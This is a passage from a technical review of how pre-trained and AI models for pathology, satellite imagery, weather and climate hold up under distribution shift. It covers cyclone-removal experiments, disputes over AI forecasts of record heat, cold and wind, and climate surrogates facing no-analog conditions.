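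UNI2-h reached 0.91 with both methods, so the improvement does not depend on an unpublished recipe. But a higher index does not necessarily mean fewer wrong diagnoses at a new hospital, and Filiot and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure such errors directly.

### Satellite images from new places and sensors

Two satellites may record different spectral bands or levels of detail, and the same crop can look different in another country or season. *EarthShift* (Doerksen and Kerner, 2026) tested eight foundation models for satellite images on 11 tasks and five kinds of shift, including changes of place, date, sensor and scale. Each task paired a familiar dataset with a shifted one.

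The models did about 20% worse on the shifted data (the abstract of the preprint says 15% to 20%), whatever their design, size or training method. They were about as robust as general-purpose vision models and as networks trained only on labelled data for the task. No model was consistently the most robust. With full fine-tuning, the top three each came first on one or two kinds of shift.

As with the error ratio, models can be similarly robust but differ in accuracy, so a pre-trained model may still be the better choice. Some of the drop may occur because the shifted datasets are harder for any model.

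The 20% average doesn't show which shift does the most damage, and even separate figures for each kind would be hard to interpret. *RSPDBench* (2026) points out that benchmarks like this one typically change several things at once. Two datasets from different countries, for example, may also come from different sensors.

More specialised tests suggest that models do worse when either the sensor or the place changes. In *GeoCrossBench*, which tests models on satellites with different bands, performance fell by 5% to 25% when the test images had bands missing from training. The best existing satellite models did no better than DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model. Gordon, Belongie and colleagues (2026) tested pre-trained models on five environmental tasks with data from around the world. Pre-training tended to make models more robust when labelled data were scarce, but the models still generalised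 poorly to new places.

These satellite results mostly involve unfamiliar inputs, so they provide little evidence about whether pre-training corrects bias. They are more of a challenge to the other half of the rule, that pre-training helps with extrapolation. The pre-training images may not have covered the new conditions well enough, or the relation between image and label may change from place to place, which pre-training can't correct. However, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that pre-training gave some effective robustness on satellite images from later years.

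*Geospatial foundation models and deep learning for climate resilience* (2026) reviewed 137 studies and found that 25 had held out whole regions but only two had held out a sensor. None of the ten studies that fine-tuned a foundation model held out a sensor.

### What larger and more varied pre-training data change

The pathology results support the view that pre-training does not remove dataset bias. All 20 models in PathoROB kept some of the hospital signature, which could cause classifiers built on their features to make wrong diagnoses. Pre-training may even teach a network to encode this signature, because learning from unlabelled images rewards it for detecting any consistent difference between them, medically relevant or not.

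These tests didn't include models trained from scratch, however, so they don't show whether pre-training makes a model rely on the signature more or less. In the closest comparison, *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026), 12 pathology foundation models were consistently more robust than conventional image networks to realistic image changes and unfamiliar data. Pre-training can therefore be very useful at a new hospital even though it leaves the bias in place.

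More pre-training data usually makes a model more robust, but not always. Ebbert and Della Corte report a correlation of 0.692 between the amount of training data and robustness across the 20 PathoROB models. In the test by de Jong and colleagues, Virchow2 had a robustness index of 1.2, compared with 0.93 for Virchow, which has the same architecture but was trained on about half as many slides. Phikon-v2 had a lower index than Phikon, even though it was trained on more than ten times as many patches.

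The variety of training data may matter more than its quantity. BIFOLD reports that the most robust models in PathoROB were larger ones trained on more diverse data and ones that learned from text reports as well as images. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* (2025) concludes that data diversity matters more than volume, though for predictive performance in general. Yajnik and colleagues, however, found that medium-sized models were at least as resilient as larger ones.

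Data that vary the stain and scanner while keeping the tissue the same seem especially effective. Fine-tuning raised Phikon-v2 from the lowest robustness of the ten models to about the level of H-Optimus-0 without fine-tuning. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven models on soft-tissue tumours with controlled changes of stain and scanner. Several foundation models were encouragingly robust, particularly when the task's training data included a few slides with varied stains. A hospital that buys a new scanner could create similar data by rescanning some of its old slides, for which it already has diagnoses.

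## Weather and climate beyond the historical record

An AI weather model learns from a reconstruction of past weather. Most use ERA5, for which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) combined observations with a physics-based model to estimate the state of the whole atmosphere at regular intervals. If x(t) is the state at time t, the network M learns to predict the state a short time later:

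x(t + Δt) = M(x(t))

FourCastNet, an early model of this kind, predicts 20 variables in steps of six hours. To forecast five days ahead it runs 20 times, each time starting from its own last prediction. Such models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physics-based ones, according to Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*

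A physics-based model solves equations of motion, which apply to record temperatures as much as to ordinary ones, whereas a neural network learns from only a few decades of examples. As the climate warms, more of the weather the network has to forecast will fall outside the range of those examples.

### New to one place or new to the planet

In July 2022 the temperature in the United Kingdom reached 40°C for the first time. A global weather model uses the same network everywhere, so it may have learned how such heat develops from countries where it is common. GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, forecast Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, possibly because that storm resembled past extremes in other regions.

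Sun and colleagues point out that climate scientists usually call weather unprecedented by comparing it with local history, whereas AI models typically scale each variable by its global average and spread. A local record may therefore resemble weather elsewhere in the training data. A combination of wind, pressure and humidity can also be absent from the training data without breaking any record. Only weather unlike anything in the training data from anywhere on Earth is clearly an out-of-support shift.

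### Removing the strongest cyclones

Sun and colleagues created such a shift on purpose. They measured a tropical cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. They trained FourCastNet from scratch five times on each of five versions of the ERA5 data, then tested all 25 networks on 20 later cyclones with central pressures below 970 hectopascals (hPa), roughly Category 5.

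| Removed from the training data | Forecasts of the strongest cyclones |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, sparing all strong cyclones | About the same |
| Every moment with a tropical pressure below 988 hPa (also a quarter) | Rarely stronger than 980 hPa |
| Only such moments in the Western Pacific | Much better there than with no strong cyclones |
| Only such moments in the North Atlantic | Much better there than with no strong cyclones |

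The networks trained without strong tropical cyclones did well for about a day if the forecast began while the storm was weak. Once the real storm neared 988 hPa, the predicted strengthening slowed sharply. If the storm was already stronger than that when the forecast began, they predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all their forecasts stayed above 980 hPa for five days, so a forecaster would have expected a moderate storm and had no sign that anything was wrong.

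Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem, because these networks predicted global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones about as well as the other networks did.

The networks' training data did contain pressures below 988 hPa, in storms outside the tropics. Those storms draw their energy from temperature differences between air masses, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing water vapour, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two. Strong tropical cyclones from another ocean were far more useful as training data, because they work in the same way as the cyclones being predicted. For 3 of 13 Western Pacific storms, networks trained without strong Western Pacific cyclones matched those trained on all the data.

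The test is harsh because it leaves a wide gap between the strongest training storms and the test storms. A model trained on all of ERA5 has seen many Category 5 cyclones, and the next record storm would probably be much closer to its training data. But the strengthening slowed near the edge of the training range, so a small gap could matter too. Sun and colleagues expect other models to behave similarly because they learn in the same way. They tested only FourCastNet, however, which they chose partly because it takes much less computing to train.

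Newer models can forecast cyclones very well when the training data includes strong ones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three models on 178 storms. One of them, FGN, predicted the storm's path better than ECMWF's physics-based forecasts for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. It also located the strong winds and low pressures more accurately. These results are consistent with the removal experiment, which concerned the strength of storms unlike any in training.

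### Three AI models on record heat, cold and wind

Retraining a weather model many times takes a lot of compute, so Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested existing models on real record-breaking weather in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. For each point on a global grid and each calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the highest wind speed in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. The weather in 2020 broke these records 162,751 times for heat, 32,991 times for cold and 53,345 times for wind. The counts are so high because one heatwave can set records at many neighbouring points.

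On all weather over land, the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi mostly had smaller errors than HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. For record-breaking weather, HRES did better at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast is made), especially the shortest ones. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record.

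Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation and behave as if their predictions had a soft upper limit. Sebastian Engelke, one of the researchers, says in a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release (KIT, 2026) that "physics-based models remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

### Why an average looks too low on record days

Two studies from October 2026 dispute this interpretation: *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) and *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026). Both start from the fact that the three AI models are deterministic, meaning they give a single value for each place and time. A network trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes.

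Suppose today's weather could lead to 36, 38, 40, 42 or 44°C, all equally likely, and the record is 41°C. The best forecast of the average is 40°C. Over many such days it has no bias, but the picture changes if one scores only the days that turned out to be extreme:

| Days scored | Average outcome | Forecast | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40°C | 40°C | 0 |
| Record broken | 43°C | 40°C | −3°C |
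| Record broken by more than 2°C | 44°C | 40°C | −4°C |

The forecast is as good as a forecast of the average can be, yet it looks too low on record days and worse as the margin grows. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove this in general. With μ for the average forecast, Z for the outcome and u for the threshold,

average error on selected days = μ − E[Z | Z > u]

Selecting days above u discards the lower outcomes, so the average of the remaining outcomes is higher than μ. Raising u never lowers that average. Errors that grow with the record margin are therefore not evidence of a limit on what a model can predict. The proof holds for one forecast situation at a time, so it doesn't establish how steep the curve should be when thousands of situations are pooled.

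The same example shows why the AI models predict too few records. The record is broken on 40% of these days, but a model that forecasts 40°C never predicts that. HRES is a single simulation, which is more like one draw from the five outcomes than their average, so it would predict records about as often as they happen.

But this does not explain why HRES had smaller errors on record days. Wessel and colleagues attribute that to HRES being a single simulation, which doesn't shrink towards the average, but HRES must have some other advantage. In the example, a random draw would also average 40°C on record days, 3°C too low, and its typical error would be larger, at 4.2°C compared with 3.2°C. Wessel and colleagues found that on record days HRES was above the average of ECMWF's own set of simulations more than 80% of the time, whereas an ordinary member should be above it about half the time.

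### Two versions of the truth

One likely reason is the data used for scoring. Following common practice, Zhang and colleagues mostly scored the AI models against ERA5 but scored HRES against its own analysis, the state from which each HRES forecast starts. Both datasets are estimates, and ECMWF produced ERA5 with an older version of its model on a grid of about 31 km and the 2022 HRES analysis with a much newer version on a grid of about 9 km. They can therefore disagree about whether a given afternoon set a record.

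Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid and scored every model against both datasets. These are the typical errors of two-day forecasts on the days that set records in ERA5:

| Record | Model | Scored against ERA5 | Scored against the HRES analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat (°C) | HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 |
| Heat (°C) | GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 |
| Cold (°C) | HRES | 2.51 | 1.25 |
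| Cold (°C) | GraphCast | 2.00 | 1.69 |
| Wind (m/s) | HRES | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| Wind (m/s) | GraphCast | 1.59 | 1.51 |

For heat and cold, the better model depends entirely on the dataset. For wind, HRES wins either way.

Zhang and colleagues had anticipated some of these objections. They used the HRES analysis to score versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather adapted for operational use, and HRES was still more accurate. They reached the same conclusion when they avoided the selection problem by choosing days on which the forecast, instead of the observation, exceeded the record. Van Velthoven and colleagues ran a similar check on only the cases where both HRES and an AI model predicted a record. For heat, the AI models were more accurate when scored against ERA5 and HRES was more accurate when scored against its own analysis, so even without the selection problem, the result depends on which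 data one trusts.

### Scoring the tail without selecting the days

A forecast that gives a range of outcomes allows a fairer test. Weather services already run a physics-based model many times from slightly different starting points to produce a set of forecasts called an ensemble. Newer AI models also produce ensembles, and they are trained to predict the whole distribution of outcomes accurately.

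To score an ensemble on extremes, Van Velthoven and colleagues use a threshold-weighted score. Let F(z) be the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most z, and let x be the actual temperature. For heat, with threshold u, the score is

∫ᵤ^∞ [F(z) − 1(x ≤ z)]² dz

where 1(x ≤ z) is 1 if x is at most z and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. For cold, the integral covers the values below the threshold instead. The score ignores everything on the ordinary side of the threshold, but it covers every day, including those on which no record fell. A forecast that gives a high probability to a record that doesn't happen is penalised.

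In the example with five equally likely temperatures and a record of 41°C, three forecasts would have these average scores:

| Forecast | Record days only | All days |
|---|---|---|
| 20% for each of the five temperatures | 1.04 | 0.56 |
| Always 40°C | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| Always 44°C | 1.00 | 2.20 |

Scoring forecasts only on days when an extreme occurred can reward exaggeration, even with a score designed for extremes. On record days alone, the forecaster who always predicts 44°C scores slightly better than the one who gives the correct probabilities, but over all days that forecaster scores much worse.

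### Four AI ensembles

Van Velthoven and colleagues applied the score to four AI ensembles (ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini) and to ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They scored forecasts of temperature and wind over land in 2022, and took the earlier records from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2021. To test more extreme events, they also raised the threshold above the old record, in units of the local year-to-year variation in monthly extremes. The table shows how much each AI ensemble reduced the score relative to ECMWF's ensemble, with ERA5 as the truth. Negative figures mean the AI ensemble did worse.

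| Record | Lead time | At the old record | Two standard deviations beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 2 days | 18% to 34% | 55% to 62% |
| Heat | 10 days | 2% to 10% | 26% to 46% |
| Cold | 2 days | 34% to 41% | 20% to 42% |
| Cold | 10 days | 9% to 17% | Three better, U-Cast −4% |
| Wind | 2 days | Three better by 16% to 19%, GenCast-mini −29% | Three better, GenCast-mini −37% |
| Wind | 10 days | Three better, GenCast-mini worse | Only ArchesWeatherGen better |

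The AI ensembles clearly still worked beyond the local record. GenCast-mini may have done poorly on wind because it is a deliberately small version of GenCast.

The large gains on extreme heat are less impressive than they look. Only 28 cases in the year were two standard deviations beyond the old record, and some probably belonged to the same heatwave. In the two-day forecasts, ECMWF's ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred, so most of the AI advantage came from fewer false alarms. On the 28 cases, three of the four AI ensembles had worse threshold-weighted scores than ECMWF's. ECMWF's false alarms may also be partly artificial, because the thresholds came from ERA5, whose climate differs slightly from that of ECMWF's ensemble.

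The cold result is stronger evidence of skill on real extremes. For two-day forecasts at the deeper threshold, all four AI ensembles did better than ECMWF's ensemble on the cold records that actually happened, and WeatherNext 2's score was about half of ECMWF's.

When forecasts were scored against the HRES analysis, the AI models lost much of their advantage on milder heat records. With this scoring, the three ensembles trained only on ERA5 were generally worse than ECMWF's ensemble when the threshold was the old record, but mostly better at higher thresholds.

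### Record heat measured at weather stations

Wessel and colleagues studied only heat, but they used a finer grid and a third source of ground truth. They tested WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast, on forecasts up to five days ahead in 2022. They also tested a version of ECMWF's ensemble with a simple statistical correction fitted to earlier forecasts, because weather services rarely publish the raw output.

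With the HRES analysis as the truth, the results for record heat were:

| Ensemble | Improvement in predicting whether a record falls (3 days ahead) | Records hotter than every member |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, raw | – | 39% to 45% |
| ECMWF, corrected | 14% | 9% to 16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11% to 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9% to 17% |

(The improvement is in the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. The last column covers all lead times.)

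The statistical correction removed nearly all of the gap in missed records. Much of the raw ensemble's difficulty with heat was therefore a systematic error detectable from past forecasts, and comparing AI models with raw physics-based output overstates their practical advantage. The AI ensembles still gave better probabilities than the corrected ensemble.

The results were mixed when forecasts were scored against ERA5, and ECMWF's raw ensemble was better at predicting whether records would be broken at midnight UTC. A version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 showed the opposite pattern in 2020. It beat ECMWF's ensemble when scored against ERA5 but was the worst model when scored against the HRES analysis. The AI models had learned the peculiarities of their training data as well as the weather.

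Wessel and colleagues checked the forecasts against thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 beat ECMWF's raw ensemble by 10% three days ahead and by 19% twelve hours later, when it is daytime over most of the world's land. WeatherGen beat it by 7% and 16%. This is the best evidence that the advantage on record heat is real, although both ERA5 and the HRES analysis use data from these stations, so the test is not fully independent. Even so, about half of the station records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for ECMWF's. Some of these misses are expected because a forecast for a grid cell smooths over local hot spots.

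Running a deterministic model from randomly varied starting states is not enough to get the same benefit. In *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026) ran FuXi, GraphCast and a third model from 50 slightly different versions of each starting state. The resulting ensembles came closer to ECMWF's ensemble and to an AI model trained to produce ensembles, but still performed worse than both.

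### What remains of the original claim

The measurements of Zhang and colleagues are better supported than their explanation. The deterministic models do predict too few records. When Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the analysis for 2020, ERA5 contained 2,676 wind records and 1,084 cold records. FuXi's two-day forecasts contained 1,096 and 694, and its ten-day forecasts 38 and 19. A single-valued forecast from such a model is therefore not a sound basis for deciding whether a record is likely.

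The claim that AI models in general cannot predict beyond local records no longer holds for temperature, but it is still open for wind. HRES had smaller errors than all three deterministic AI models on observed wind records, whichever dataset Van Velthoven and colleagues used to select the records or measure the errors. But when both HRES and an AI model predicted a wind record, the AI model's forecast was closer to ERA5. Among the ensembles, only ArchesWeatherGen kept its advantage on the most extreme winds ten days ahead.

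Neither October study tests models on weather that is new to the whole planet, because both define records locally and use models trained on all the available weather. The cyclone experiment is still the most direct evidence on that question, and its result was discouraging. The October studies also rely mainly on data from 2022, and neither covers extreme rain.

### Climates without precedent

Climate scientists face a larger shift, because greenhouse gases are pushing the whole climate outside its past range. In *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts*, Agana Navarro, Wolf and colleagues (2026) call a climate state "no-analog" when the forces acting on the climate have taken it beyond anything in the historical training data.

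Their models are surrogates for two physics-based climate models. The inputs are four substances in the air (carbon dioxide, methane, sulphur dioxide and soot), and the outputs are monthly maps of temperature and rainfall. Future concentrations are higher, so this is at least a covariate shift. It may also be a conditional shift, because oceans take decades to warm and the same concentration can therefore occur with different temperatures, depending on earlier concentrations.

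A common weakness of such tests is leakage, because developers often train on simulations of the future as well as the past. Agana Navarro and colleagues therefore trained only on simulations of 1850 to 2014. They then tested on 2015 to 2023 and on two scenarios up to 2100, one with low emissions and one with very high emissions. They compared ClimaX, a foundation model pre-trained on climate simulations, with two smaller networks, a U-Net and a ConvLSTM. These are the changes in error relative to held-out months from 1850 to 2014, for the climate model with the larger changes:

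| Test | Output | U-Net | ConvLSTM | ClimaX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2023 | Temperature | −2.9% | −3.6% | +4.8% |
| 2015–2023 | Rainfall | +2.3% | +1.9% | +5.2% |
| Low emissions | Temperature | −3.6% | −4.2% | +4.6% |
| Low emissions | Rainfall | +4.2% | +3.8% | +4.8% |
| High emissions | Temperature | −3.9% | −4.6% | +8.2% |
| High emissions | Rainfall | +7.2% | +6.7% | +8.4% |

Agana Navarro and colleagues describe a trade-off between accuracy and stability. ClimaX had the lowest error in every test, but its error rose the most. Like the error ratio, the relative change in error is a poor basis for choosing a model. ClimaX is still the better choice for someone who needs a rainfall projection for the high-emissions scenario.

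The small changes don't show that any of these networks is robust, because all of them fitted even the historical data badly. Their errors were between 0.8 and 1.1, while the best surrogates reach 0.2 to 0.3. A network that has learned little about how the climate responds to carbon dioxide has little accuracy to lose when carbon dioxide rises. Agana Navarro and colleagues attribute the high errors partly to standard training settings and partly to how little the inputs vary before 2014.

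The study also can't isolate the effect of pre-training, because ClimaX has a different design from the other two networks and was not also trained from scratch for comparison. ClimaX's pre-training data included historical runs from the same family of climate simulations, so its errors may be lower than they would be on a completely unfamiliar climate model.

### What pre-training could add

For weather, further training helps most clearly in adapting a model to a new dataset. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four machine-learning ensembles, of which only WeatherNext 2 was pre-trained on ERA5 and then fine-tuned on the HRES analysis, which also provides the starting conditions for its forecasts. Scored against that analysis on all temperatures two days ahead, its error was 31% lower than that of ECMWF's ensemble. The other three, trained only on ERA5, had errors 43% to 61% higher. The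 two datasets give different temperatures for the same weather, which is a conditional shift, so fine-tuning on the new relation is the natural remedy. WeatherNext 2 also has a different design and more recent training data, so not all of the gap is due to fine-tuning.

The cyclone experiment suggests that pre-training data for extremes would have to include similarly extreme events with the same physics, and that a large archive of ordinary weather would not be enough. Strong tropical cyclones from another ocean helped the networks, while storms with equally low pressure but different physics did not. Every network started from random weights, so the experiment did not test pre-training directly, but the results fit the rule that pre-training helps with new inputs if the earlier data cover them and follow the same relation.

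Sun and colleagues warn against assuming that foundation models solve the problem. Most still learn to predict the next state from the current one. Some first learn to fill in hidden parts of the data, but this alone does not give them more examples of the rarest storms.

Physics-based models could supply the missing examples. Sun and colleagues suggest using a fast AI model to pick out simulations that seem to be heading towards an extreme event, then running the computationally intensive physics-based model on those. The resulting storms could be added to the training data. Adding artificial storms made separately would be harder, because each has to fit into a realistic state of the rest of the atmosphere. Otherwise, the network may learn something that never happens.
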